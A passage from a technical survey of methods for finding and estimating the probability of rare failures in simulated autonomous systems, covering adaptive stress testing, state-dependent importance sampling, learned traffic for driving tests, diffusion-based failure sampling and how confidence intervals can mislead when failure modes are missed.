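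Suppose a simulator draws one vertical speed per second for each of two aircraft, so a 36-second path contains 72 numbers. Switching from feet per second to feet per minute makes each number 60 times larger and its probability density 60 times smaller. The density of the path falls by a factor of 60⁷², or about 10¹²⁸, although the flight and its risk are the same.

Changing units does not affect the ranking of paths with the same number of disturbances, but it can affect the ranking of paths with different lengths. Another of Lee and colleagues' near-collisions came after 48 seconds and had a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, about 12 times that of the 36-second path. If each extra second added one speed per aircraft, switching from knots to miles per hour would reduce the longer path's density by a factor 29 times larger than the shorter path's, reversing their order. Paths within a single search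 can also end at different times, so the choice of units can change which path the search returns.

Changing the variable can move the peak even for a single disturbance. Suppose a self-driving car hands control back to its driver, who takes over after a random delay. The delay has a median of one second, and its natural logarithm has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The handover fails if the delay is under 0.1 or over 7.5 seconds.

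| | Under 0.1 seconds | Over 7.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest density, per second of delay | 0.28 | 0.007 |
| Highest density, per unit of log delay | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Probability | 1.1% | 2.2% |

A search over the delay in seconds would report the short delay as the most likely failure, while a search over its logarithm would report the long delay. The probabilities are the same in both cases. The choice of variable does not affect importance sampling either, because each weight is a ratio of two densities, and changing the variable multiplies both by the same factor. Structural engineers avoid the ambiguity by always searching for the design point in standard normal variables.

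If two failure paths have the same starting state, variables and length, the ratio of their densities shows which has the more probable immediate surroundings. Lipkis and Agogino therefore go too far when they conclude that the density of a failure path is not meaningful in relative terms as well as absolute ones ("in either absolute or relative terms"). However, the ratio cannot be used to rank failure modes, because it does not show how much of those surroundings fails or how far each mode extends.

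With discrete disturbances, a failure path's probability is a true probability, so it is a lower bound on the failure probability from that starting state. If a regulator allowed at most one failure in a million runs, the most likely failure path in the switch example would be enough to reject the system without any sampling. Adding the probabilities of different failure paths raises the bound slowly. The 121 most likely paths give 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the actual failure probability is 52 times that. A tester who controls the simulator through seeds must also check that the disturbances differ, because two lists of seeds can produce the same path.

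### Does importance sampling ignore the sequence?

Lee and colleagues objected that importance sampling and the cross-entropy method do not "leverage the sequential structure of the problem". They cite three studies of aircraft and cars, by Kim and Kochenderfer, Zhao and colleagues, and O'Kelly and colleagues. The objection is fair because all three studies choose an altered distribution before a run begins and do not adjust it during the run.

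Some rare-event simulation methods also use the sequence of steps in a run. Splitting copies runs partway through, much as the tree search goes back to a promising point and continues with new random draws. Splitting keeps track of what fraction of a run each copy represents. The tree search keeps no such record, so the share of its runs that fail is not an estimate of anything. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin's importance sampling for repairable machines and Dupuis and Wang's proposals also choose each step according to the current state.

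In 2010, five years before adaptive stress testing appeared, Chryssanthacopoulos, Kochenderfer and Williams used step-by-step importance sampling to estimate the probability of aircraft conflicts. Their method relied on dynamic programming, which works backwards through a table of states, and was limited to small, discrete problems. The better objection at the time was that nobody had a sequential proposal distribution that could handle a large continuous simulator.

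Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, tested how much a sequential proposal helps. A controller had to keep a pendulum upright for 20 time steps while random torques pushed it to either side. The failure probability was about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with continuous torques and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ with five fixed torques. They compared a cross-entropy proposal that ignored the pendulum's state with a neural network that used it. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true probability, over ten repetitions with 50,000 runs each:

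| Method | Fixed torques, one proposal | Fixed torques, four proposals | Continuous torques, one proposal | Continuous torques, two proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ignores the state | 51% | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| Neural network, uses the state | 22% | 11% | 51% | 10% |

Crude Monte Carlo had an error of about 100% in both versions. Using the state cut the error by more than half in three of the four comparisons. It made no difference in the fourth, with continuous torques and a single proposal, where the network's estimates were consistently about half the true value. The network drew each torque from a normal distribution, which has only one peak, and it usually learned to topple the pendulum in one direction. With two proposals, each could specialize in one direction. Corso and colleagues report that their methods failed in early tests with many disturbances at each step.

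Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, extend the idea to longer runs. A static proposal for 100 steps with three disturbances each has to describe 300 numbers at once. Theirs is a neural network that takes the current state and describes only the next three. To train it, the algorithm keeps a set of runs and repeats these steps:

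1. Draw a new run from the current proposal to compete with each run in the set.
2. Give each run a weight, the usual importance weight multiplied by a score that rises smoothly from near 0 for safe runs to near 1 for failures.
3. Replace the old run with the new one if the new weight is higher. Otherwise, replace it with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one.
4. Refit the network to the resulting set.

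The set gradually comes to resemble draws from the failure distribution. On a pendulum, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it found failures on both sides, which a fixed push to the left could not do. Across four test systems, Delecki and colleagues report more accurate estimates than those from crude Monte Carlo and earlier importance sampling methods. The proposal that Yang and colleagues use for rare language model outputs is also sequential, because it is itself a language model and chooses each token based on the ones before it.

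### What a single path is good for

The search is still the better tool for some jobs, such as deciding what to repair. Engineers can replay the failures it finds to check what the system observed and which advice it gave, which they can't learn from a failure probability alone. Lee and colleagues passed their near-collisions to the ACAS X team while the system was still in development and such details could influence its design.

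Repeated searches can also find failure modes beyond the first. Once engineers fix the fault in the first five switches, the most likely failure path has eight switches on, and the next search would look for that path. This works only if engineers can fix the faults or the tester can exclude failures already found.

The search also requires less of the simulator than importance sampling does, and it is less sensitive to a likelihood that is wrong by a constant factor. Such an error leaves the ranking of paths unchanged if every failure scores above every safe run, but it would multiply an importance sampling estimate by that factor.

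A single failure is also enough to refute a claim that a system is safe. Sitorus and colleagues treat the ship collisions they find as counterexamples to such claims, so they don't need to estimate how often collisions happen.

### Sampling for a first failure

A tester who only wants to find one failure quickly can also use random sampling. If a fraction r of the draws from a proposal fail, the first failure takes 1/r draws on average, so r is the right measure of a proposal for this purpose, though not for estimation.

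Many proposals produce a failure within a few draws. Among these, Cohen (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, chooses the one whose typical failures have the highest nominal probability. Cohen proves that for independent draws, this choice also minimizes *guesswork* as sequences get longer, apart from factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. A sequence's guesswork is the number of sequences someone would have to check, from most to least probable, before reaching it. The target is again essentially the most likely failure path, reached by random sampling.

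Cohen's example amounts to tossing a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A sequence of tosses counts as a failure if at most 60% are heads, or if between 97% and 99% are. The recommended coin for estimating the failure probability by sampling lands heads 60% of the time under classical theory and 99% of the time under Cohen's criterion. Each coin produces a failure in about two attempts.

For 200 tosses, a particular sequence with 198 heads is about 10⁴⁷ times as probable as one with 120 heads, but there are about 10⁵³ times as many sequences with 120. Sequences with at most 60% heads account for about 99% of the failure probability, calculated from exact binomial probabilities. The 99% coin almost never produces one of these sequences, so a typical estimate based on that coin would be about 80 times too low.

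Cohen also considers testers who can alter the nominal distribution only slightly. Two groups of failures may then be equally close to that distribution, and classical theory gives no reason to aim for one over the other. Cohen's criterion selects the group whose individual sequences are more probable.

Cohen describes the failures found this way as the most representative examples. In the coin example, they come from a group with about 1% of the failure probability, so they are representative only in the sense that each sequence is unsurprising on its own. The method also requires knowing in advance which proportions of heads count as failures. A tester looking for unknown faults in a controller would first have to find the failure region, which is what adaptive stress testing was designed to do.

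## Turning found failures into probability estimates

Once adaptive stress testing has found a failure, a tester can estimate how likely that kind of failure is by sampling runs near it and weighting them. Lipkis and Agogino described a simple way to do this in 2023. Other methods learn where to sample from the state of the simulation, from weaker versions of the system under test, or from a growing collection of failures.

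### Sampling around a found path

The search returns a sequence of disturbances x*, with one value x*ₜ for each step. Lipkis and Agogino shift the nominal distribution so that it centres on x*, and mix in some of the original. If the disturbances average zero, each step of a run goes as follows:

1. Draw a disturbance from the nominal distribution.
2. With probability 1 − ε, add x*ₜ to it. Otherwise leave it alone. Call the result xₜ.
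3. Multiply the weight of the run by p(xₜ) / [εp(xₜ) + (1 − ε)p(xₜ − x*ₜ)].
4. Advance the simulator by one step using xₜ.

The estimate is the total weight of the failing runs divided by the total number of runs. The tester must be able to change the disturbances and compute their probability densities, so a simulator that accepts only random seeds is not enough. If the disturbances have hard limits, shifting their distribution would produce impossible values, so Lipkis and Agogino suggest choosing another distribution by hand, such as a truncated normal.

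For standard normal disturbances, the most likely failure path is the design point, so the shifted distribution is the one structural engineers already use. Mixing at each step is less familiar, and it limits the weights less than mixing once per run. With ε = 0.05, a single step can multiply the weight by at most 20, but ten steps can multiply it by up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. Deciding once per run whether to shift, as in an ordinary defensive mixture, would limit the weight to 20 for the whole run.

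Lipkis and Agogino also say that a run which fails early should continue to the last step, so that all runs are the same length. This isn't necessary with a single path. Stopping at the failure and using the weight accumulated so far also gives an unbiased estimate, as in Siegmund's sequential tests. The estimate is less noisy because the factors from later steps average 1 and would only add variation.

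To use several paths, the tester picks one at random for each run and samples every step around it. The run's weight is p(x) divided by the average density of all the proposals. If one failure needs a steady push to the left and another a steady push to the right, picking a new path at every step would tend to cancel the pushes, and the run would reach neither failure. The paths should come from separate searches, to avoid near copies of the same failure.

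*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* estimates bounds on the failure probability instead of the probability itself, because importance sampling on a black box can produce dangerous underestimates that the usual diagnostics do not detect. A neural network first learns which disturbances cause failure, and the sampler then builds its proposal distribution from the most likely points in the learned failure region.

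### An aircraft landing in gusts

A single path is useful only for the state where the search began. To cover many starting states, Lipkis and Agogino train a neural network that takes the current state and outputs the disturbance most likely to lead to failure. The sampler then centres each draw on the network's output instead of on x*ₜ.

Their test is a toy aircraft that flies towards a runway and never corrects its course. Its starting offset from the centre line has a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten gusts then push it sideways, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. It fails if it lands more than 1 unit from the centre line. The exact failure probability is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, so crude Monte Carlo would need about 2.5 trillion landings on average to produce one failure.

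Lipkis and Agogino trained the network on 25,000 landings and then sampled ten million more. They estimated the failure probability at 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low, and reported a standard deviation of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is impressively close for such a rare event, but the standard deviation is probably much too small.

The sampler changes the gusts but still draws the starting position from its nominal distribution. In a typical real failure, the aircraft starts about 5.4 standard deviations from the centre line, and ten million nominal draws contain fewer than one such start on average. About half the failure probability therefore comes from starting positions that the sample barely includes. Even with an ideal proposal for the gusts, ten million runs would give a relative error of about 300%. If the sampler also shifted the starting position and aimed half the runs at each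 side of the runway, about 840 runs would give a relative error of 10%.

Lipkis and Agogino warn that their estimates tend to be too low. The sampler can concentrate on one part of the failure region, and networks that had not finished training consistently gave underestimates. In that case, the result may be only a lower bound on the failure probability. The problem gets worse in longer runs, where a shifted nominal distribution is a poorer match for the failure distribution.

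They suggest using crude Monte Carlo for an upper bound, even if it finds no failures. This is a sensible check on whether the estimate has missed something common, but the bound is loose when failures are very rare. Ten million landings without a failure would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 750,000 times the true probability.

### Proposals that depend on the current state

The ideal proposal requires h(s), the chance of failure from each state s. Dynamic programming can compute a table of h for small problems, as in the 2010 aircraft study by Chryssanthacopoulos, Kochenderfer and Williams, but the table soon becomes too large as state variables are added. With eight variables and 20 possible values for each, it would need about 26 billion entries.

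Corso's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), reduces this problem by splitting a simulation with several other road users into smaller problems, solving each separately, and combining the results. This works better than learning the whole problem from scratch. Because developers test a system repeatedly as they improve it, Corso also reuses what was learned from earlier tests about the chance of failure.

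Corso and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks in 2022, and compared two ways of training them. The policy-gradient version adjusts the proposal directly. After each batch of runs, it changes the network's parameters in the direction that increases

Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) Σₜ ln q(xₜ | sₜ)

Like the cross-entropy method, the algorithm uses weighted maximum likelihood and raises the failure threshold in stages, but it updates the parameters in small steps instead of solving for the best ones at once. When there are several proposals, it assigns each run to the proposal most likely to have produced it, so that each proposal can specialize.

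The value-based version learns h first and derives the proposal from it. On the pendulum test described earlier, its average errors ranged from 30% to 56% and were always larger than the policy-gradient version's. Corso and colleagues think one reason is that attempting to cover both ways of falling made training less stable for the two value-based proposals.

h is probably also hard to learn because its values are so small. An error of 0.0001 hardly affects a network's training score, but it is about five times the pendulum's failure probability. Corso and colleagues had a similar problem when they added a second network to the policy-gradient version to reduce noise in training. This network had to predict tiny failure probabilities, and it made the results worse. Results improved when they first trained the proposal to match the nominal distribution, which keeps the early weights close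 to 1. Mixing in draws from the nominal distribution did not help, because those draws almost never produced failures.

### Training on runs that compete for a place

Delecki and colleagues call their method State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling, or SPAIS. It keeps a set of runs, draws a new run to compete with each of them, and fits the proposal network to the winners. A strict pass/fail score would give zero to every run that has not failed, so the competition needs another way to compare those runs.

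SPAIS therefore replaces the score F(x) with a smooth curve during training. Let S(x) be the level function and γ the level at which the system fails. The smoothed score is

1 / (1 + exp[(γ − S(x))/β]), with β = 0.01

A run exactly at the threshold scores 0.5, one that falls short by 0.05 scores 0.0067, and one that falls short by 0.1 scores 0.000045. For safe runs, this score is nearly the same as the exponential penalty in neural bridge sampling, except that its strength is fixed instead of increasing in stages.

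The training weight of a run is p(x)/q(x) multiplied by this score. Suppose the current run has p(x)/q(x) = 1 and falls short of failure by 0.05, so its training weight is 0.0067. A new run fails clearly, so its score is close to 1. The proposal made this run 500 times more common than in real use, so its training weight is about 0.002. The new run replaces the current one with probability 0.002/0.0067, or about 30%.

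This accept-or-reject rule is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo called independent Metropolis–Hastings. Every run in the set counts equally when the network is refitted, but a run with a large weight is hard to replace and stays in the set for many rounds. This spreads its influence over many updates, whereas in an ordinary weighted fit it could dominate a single update. The network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution for the next disturbance, and initially imitates the nominal distribution.

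The final estimate uses every run drawn during training, with its ordinary importance weight and the strict failure criterion. Smoothing therefore does not bias the estimate, but including the early runs increases its variance. If the first 5,000 of 50,000 pendulum runs come from a proposal that is still close to nominal, then about nine times in ten none of them fails, and the estimate is typically 10% too low. In the remaining cases, there is usually one failure with a weight near 1, which alone adds about as much to the estimate as the true failure probability.

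### How accurate SPAIS is

Delecki and colleagues tested SPAIS on the following systems:

- A controller balances the pendulum from Corso and colleagues' test. The run fails if the pendulum leans more than 45 degrees.
- A car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The disturbances are the pedestrian's acceleration and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian.
- A collision avoidance system advises an aircraft while another aircraft changes its vertical speed at random.
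- An F-16 autopilot tries to avoid the ground after starting below 600 feet in a banked dive. The disturbances are errors in its measurements of orientation and rotation.

Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs. In each table cell, the first figure is the average error, which shows whether estimates tend to be too high or too low, and the second is the average absolute error. Both are percentages of the true probability.

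| System | Steps × disturbances per step | Failure probability | Crude Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 × 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −39 / 81 | −54 / 53 | −41 / 47 | −4 / 6 |
| Crosswalk | 100 × 5 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | +15 / 28 | −22 / 22 | −26 / 41 | −2 / 9 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 × 1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | +30 / 54 | −18 / 26 | −91 / 91 | −5 / 18 |
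| F-16 autopilot | 200 × 6 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | +39 / 74 | +63 / 113 | −91 / 94 | +6 / 9 |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method's estimates were consistently about half the true value because its proposal always pushed in the same direction and so missed one of two equally likely ways to fall. Crude Monte Carlo is unbiased, so its average errors are due to chance. A trial of 50,000 runs contains only one to three failures on average, so an average over ten trials can easily be off by 30%.

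The average errors of SPAIS are too small for this experiment to distinguish from zero. Delecki and colleagues estimated the true probabilities with ten million crude Monte Carlo runs, which produced about 200 failures for the pendulum and 660 for the F-16. Those estimates therefore have relative errors of about 4% to 7%.

The policy-gradient method might have done better on the pendulum with a second proposal. Its average error of 47% is close to what Corso and colleagues got on the same problem with one proposal, and they reached 10% with two. Its error of over 90% on the F-16, where the proposal has to generate 1,200 disturbances per run, is more important. SPAIS still worked there, with an error of 9%.

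The learned proposals also show how the systems fail. On the F-16, SPAIS increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the autopilot was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. At the crosswalk, it slowed the pedestrian down, which kept them in front of the car for longer. In the aircraft encounters, it sent the other aircraft both above and below, while the cross-entropy proposal mostly sent it below.

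### Learning from weaker versions of the system

SPAIS needs a level function to recognize runs that came close to failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) seeks a method that works when a test reports only pass or fail. It studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, which fail often early in training and rarely at the end. One agent, trained for 300,000 runs to keep a simulated humanoid standing, fell about once in 110,000 runs by the end. Collecting enough falls to learn from would have taken longer than the training.

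Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used the failures from training instead. They trained a neural network to predict whether a run would fail, given its starting condition and how far the agent's training had progressed. They then used the network to predict the final agent's failures. Early agents fall much more often than the final agent, but if both struggle with the same starting positions, the early falls show which positions are difficult. It doesn't matter if the predictions are all too high by the same factor, because the factor cancels.

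The tester controls only the starting condition x, and everything afterwards may be random. This changes the best proposal. Let f(x) be the chance that a run starting from x fails, and p the overall failure probability. It might seem natural to choose each starting condition in proportion to p(x)f(x), which is how common it is among real failures. The weight would then be p/f(x), and the mean squared contribution of a run would be

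Σ [p(x)f(x)/p] × [p/f(x)]² × f(x) = p Σ p(x) = p

if every starting condition has some chance of failing. Crude Monte Carlo has the same mean square, so this proposal would gain nothing. It visits safe-looking starting conditions so rarely that the occasional failure there gets an enormous weight.

The variance is lowest when the proposal is proportional to p(x)√f(x). If two starting conditions are equally likely under p(x) but one is 100 times as likely to lead to failure, the sampler should draw that one only ten times as often. If the starting condition fully determines the outcome, f(x) is always 0 or 1, so the square root has no effect and the formula gives the usual ideal proposal.

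To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws a starting condition from the nominal distribution, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws another. Rejected draws require only a prediction from the network. To find a failure rather than estimate its probability, the algorithm draws many starting conditions and simulates only the one with the highest predicted risk.

Uesato and colleagues compared both uses with random testing, on the humanoid and a simulated racing car. In the table, the search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimation figures are the number of runs needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time.

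| Task | Random testing | With failure predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a crash, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find a fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the crash probability, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the fall probability, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The gains are much smaller for estimation than for search because the sampler has to cover every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimates must have good coverage, since missing a kind of failure would make the variance very large. That argument is risky on its own, because a sample that misses a kind of failure also misses its contribution to the measured variance. They also checked the estimates against long crude Monte Carlo tests, with five million runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid,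 which is better evidence.

They also used the method to choose the safest of 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The agent chosen with the failure predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The method depends on weak and strong agents failing in similar ways. If the final agent has a new weakness, the predictor may rate the starting conditions that expose it as safe, and the estimate will usually be too low. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to starting conditions unlike any it has seen. They also suggest running crude Monte Carlo alongside the method, which at worst doubles the number of runs, and using the Monte Carlo estimate if those runs find several failures.

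### Traffic trained to speed up driving tests

Changing the behaviour of every vehicle around the tested car at every moment would make the weights degenerate, as the earlier example with irrelevant disturbances showed. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by letting the surrounding vehicles drive normally nearly all the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and only these moments affect the weight.

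The network's training reward comes directly from the variance of the estimate. Let q be the proposal the network is learning and b the distribution that generates the training runs. The reward for a run is

−F(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × [p(x)/b(x)]

The average of this reward over runs from b is minus the mean squared contribution of a run from q, so a higher average reward means a more precise estimate.

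Feng and colleagues generated the training runs from b, which they kept fixed throughout training, with a 1% probability of the dangerous move. They found that generating the runs from q led to underestimated crash rates. A run without a crash has a reward of zero, the highest possible, so training could appear to succeed by avoiding the crashes with the largest weights. Those crashes would then no longer appear in the training runs.

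Crashes are so rare that most of the training data carries no useful information. Feng and colleagues therefore use dense reinforcement learning, which trains only on *critical states*, where another vehicle's next move could affect the chance of a crash. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Dense reinforcement learning made progress, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data did not.

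They measured how many tests it took to get a 90% confidence interval extending 30% to either side of the estimate, which corresponds to a relative error of about 18%:

| Test | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
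| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

On the test tracks, a real Lincoln car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual vehicles. The reductions there are not directly comparable with the simulated ones because Feng and colleagues used a simpler traffic model on the tracks. Even the roughly 10,000 laps required with the realistic model were too many for an academic group. The track results show that the method can work with a physical car, but they don't give the car's crash rate in real traffic.

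In simulation, the crash rate estimated from the trained traffic agreed with the rate in normal traffic, both overall and for different types of crash. But the 234 million tests in normal traffic contained only about 37 crashes, enough to check the overall rate to within about 16% but too few to check the rarer types closely. The traffic trained against one driving model also gave accurate estimates for a second model without retraining, and was again about a thousand times faster.

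### Generating many different failures

Some methods aim to reproduce the whole failure distribution first and leave estimating the probability for later. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) does this with a *diffusion model*, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The model learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps, and here the data are sequences of disturbances. In this method, called DiFS, the model also takes as input how close to failure each sequence should come.

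1. Train the model on nominal sequences, each labelled with how close its run came to failure.
2. Generate new sequences, asking for results between the current level and actual failure.
3. Simulate them, and move the level to a score that a fixed share of them reached, usually half.
4. Retrain the model on all sequences so far that reached the previous level, and repeat until the level is failure itself.

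Failures generated by DiFS were compared with 1,000 real ones from crude Monte Carlo. For a simulated lunar lander with a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, collecting the real failures took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. DiFS used 100,000 simulations. In the table, fidelity measures how closely the generated failures resemble real ones, and coverage is the share of real failures that have a generated one nearby.

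| System | Method | Share of samples that fail | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
| F-16 autopilot | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 98% |
| F-16 autopilot | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| F-16 autopilot | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 34% |

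On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures most often, but they were nearly all alike, as one would expect from a search for the most likely failure. Its coverage of the failure distribution was low, and a proposal that stayed too close to the search's results would also cover little of it.

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate varied failures of a self-driving car at a four-way intersection. A single model works from any initial arrangement of traffic and needs no outside data or prior knowledge of the driving system.

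*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing and DiFS on a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found failures in simulation where crude Monte Carlo found none. The study applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation, to the sensor errors that caused the failures. The errors shared a few simple patterns, which engineers can use to diagnose the perception system. Earlier work on DiFS used the same analysis on the lunar lander and separated the failures into two groups, each with a steady error in the measured position and orientation.

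DiFS does not estimate the failure probability. The share of its samples that fail depends on how well the model has been trained, and the training does not use importance weights to correct for how the model generates new sequences. The trained model could serve as a proposal, but the tester would need the density q(x) with which it generates each sequence, and computing that density takes extra work for a diffusion model.

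Normalizing flows, the reversible networks that neural bridge sampling uses, make this easier. A flow turns a random point from a simple distribution into a sequence of disturbances. The sequence's probability density can be calculated from the point's density and how much the flow stretches the space around the point. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) uses the flow's simpler input space to improve importance sampling.

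In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) train several flows together. A penalty pushes the flows apart so that they do not all cover the same failure mode, and some early draws come from a broader distribution to help find new modes. Like SPAIS, the method uses a smooth approximation to the pass/fail score during training. It needs no known failures to start, and it ends with an importance sampling estimate that weights each draw using the combined density of all the flows.

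A numerical estimate still needs a statement of how far off it might be. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive guarantees for importance sampling that hold for a finite number of draws. The guarantees give a limit on the error and the probability that the error from a random sample will stay within that limit. The usual confidence interval relies on the average being close to normally distributed. When a few weights dominate, that may require far more draws than the tester has.

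## How an estimate can look sound and be wrong

A confidence interval can also fail when no large weight appears in the sample, because it reflects only the failures that the proposal reaches. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal disturbance Z is above 4 or below −4. The failure probability is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, half from each side. A tester who has found only the failure at 4 centres the proposal there and takes 10,000 draws:

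| | Typical sample | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Share of draws that fail | 50% | 50% |
| Relative variance of the weights among failing draws | 1.8 | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Relative error of the estimate | 2% | 33 million % |

The tester would report a 95% interval from about 3.0 to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the true value is 47 reported standard errors above the estimate. The effective sample size of the failing draws is 1,800, which looks adequate. More sampling won't help, because each draw has a probability of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ of falling below −4. If a million testers took a million draws each, the chance that any of them saw a failure on the negative side would be less than one in a thousand.

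The estimator is unbiased, but a single estimate can still be far off. A draw below −4 has a weight of at least e²⁴, or about 26 billion, so one such draw among 10,000 would give an estimated probability of at least 2.6 million.

Another common check is whether the weights of all draws, including safe ones, average 1. The missing failures contribute only 0.00003 to that average, so their absence would not be noticeable.

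Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. In their example, the system fails when Z is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at γ. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially. If the sample size grows only like a power of γ, the estimate converges to the probability that Z is above γ alone. An extended version of the paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems*, shows that the relative variance measured from the sample grows only in proportion to γ.

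When k is below 1, failure is more likely on the missed side. With thresholds of 4 and −3.6, the tester would still report 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a 2% error, but the true probability would be six times as high. A tester could make this mistake if the search stopped at a failure that was only locally the most likely.

### Why the measured spread of the weights misleads

A failure path x contributes q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)]², or p(x)²/q(x), to the mean squared weight. If the proposal makes a path ten times rarer, the path adds ten times as much to the variance but is also ten times less likely to be sampled, so the paths that matter most to the variance are the easiest to miss.

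Yang and colleagues give a small discrete example in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the failure region. Most batches of draws missed the other side, so the variance calculated from them was far below the true value. They conclude that the calculated variance can be least reliable where the proposal's coverage is worst.

They still use the effective sample size to adjust the training of their proposals, but only as rough feedback, because the measured value can stay high even when unseen failure modes make the true variance arbitrarily large. A low effective sample size is still a good reason to distrust an estimate.

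### When a missed region does no harm

In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers can worry too much about missed regions. Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples led many researchers to insist that a proposal cover every locally most likely failure. Finding them all can be infeasible in high dimensions, and the less likely ones may add almost nothing to the failure probability. Bai and colleagues instead judge an estimate by whether it is close to the truth with high probability at a realistic sample size, whatever its variance. They prove that, as failures become rarer, a proposal can meet this standard by covering only the most likely failure, or all of them if several are tied.

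One of their tests is a random walk of ten steps that fails if it reaches a barrier at any step. The most likely failure reaches the barrier at the last step. In the noisiest case, about a quarter of the failure probability comes from walks that cross earlier and fall back by the end. A proposal aimed only at the last step still gave good estimates, because roughly 130 draws in a sample of 10,000 were early crossings of this kind.

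The result changes if the walk can also fail by falling to a barrier on the other side, which is equally likely. The table compares a proposal that covers both directions with one that covers only the upward direction, and gives 95% intervals:

| Standard deviation of each step | Both directions | Upward only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (6.15 ± 0.47) × 10⁻⁴ | (3.18 ± 0.18) × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | (1.93 ± 0.24) × 10⁻⁷ | (0.94 ± 0.06) × 10⁻⁷ |

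The upward-only estimates are about half the true value, yet their intervals are narrower relative to the estimate than the other proposal's at all six noise levels tested. A tester who chose the proposal with the better reported precision would therefore choose the wrong one.

Bai and colleagues accept such an estimate under a weaker form of their criterion, which only requires it to capture a fixed share of the failure probability. That may be enough if only the order of magnitude matters. But a tester has to know that the missing share is small, and cannot learn this from the sample. Bai and colleagues recommend the usual variance criteria whenever all the important failure points can be found.

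### Scoring methods over repeated runs

When the true probability p is known, researchers can compare methods by repeating each estimate p̂ many times. The usual score is the mean squared relative error, the average of (p̂/p − 1)². The squared error of an underestimate is at most 1, however low the estimate is, while an estimate ten times the true value has a squared error of 81 and one a hundred times the true value has 9,801.

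A method that always reported zero would score 1, which is better than the 1.6 that crude Monte Carlo would score with 10,000 runs of the two-sided system, even though crude Monte Carlo is unbiased and its results are meaningful. Yang and colleagues found a similar case among their language model outputs. The output they estimated worst, with a true probability of around 10⁻¹⁰, showed the largest improvement over crude Monte Carlo by this score, because nearly all the estimates were too low. The score is also unstable, since a few hundred repetitions may not include the rare, huge overestimates that dominate it.

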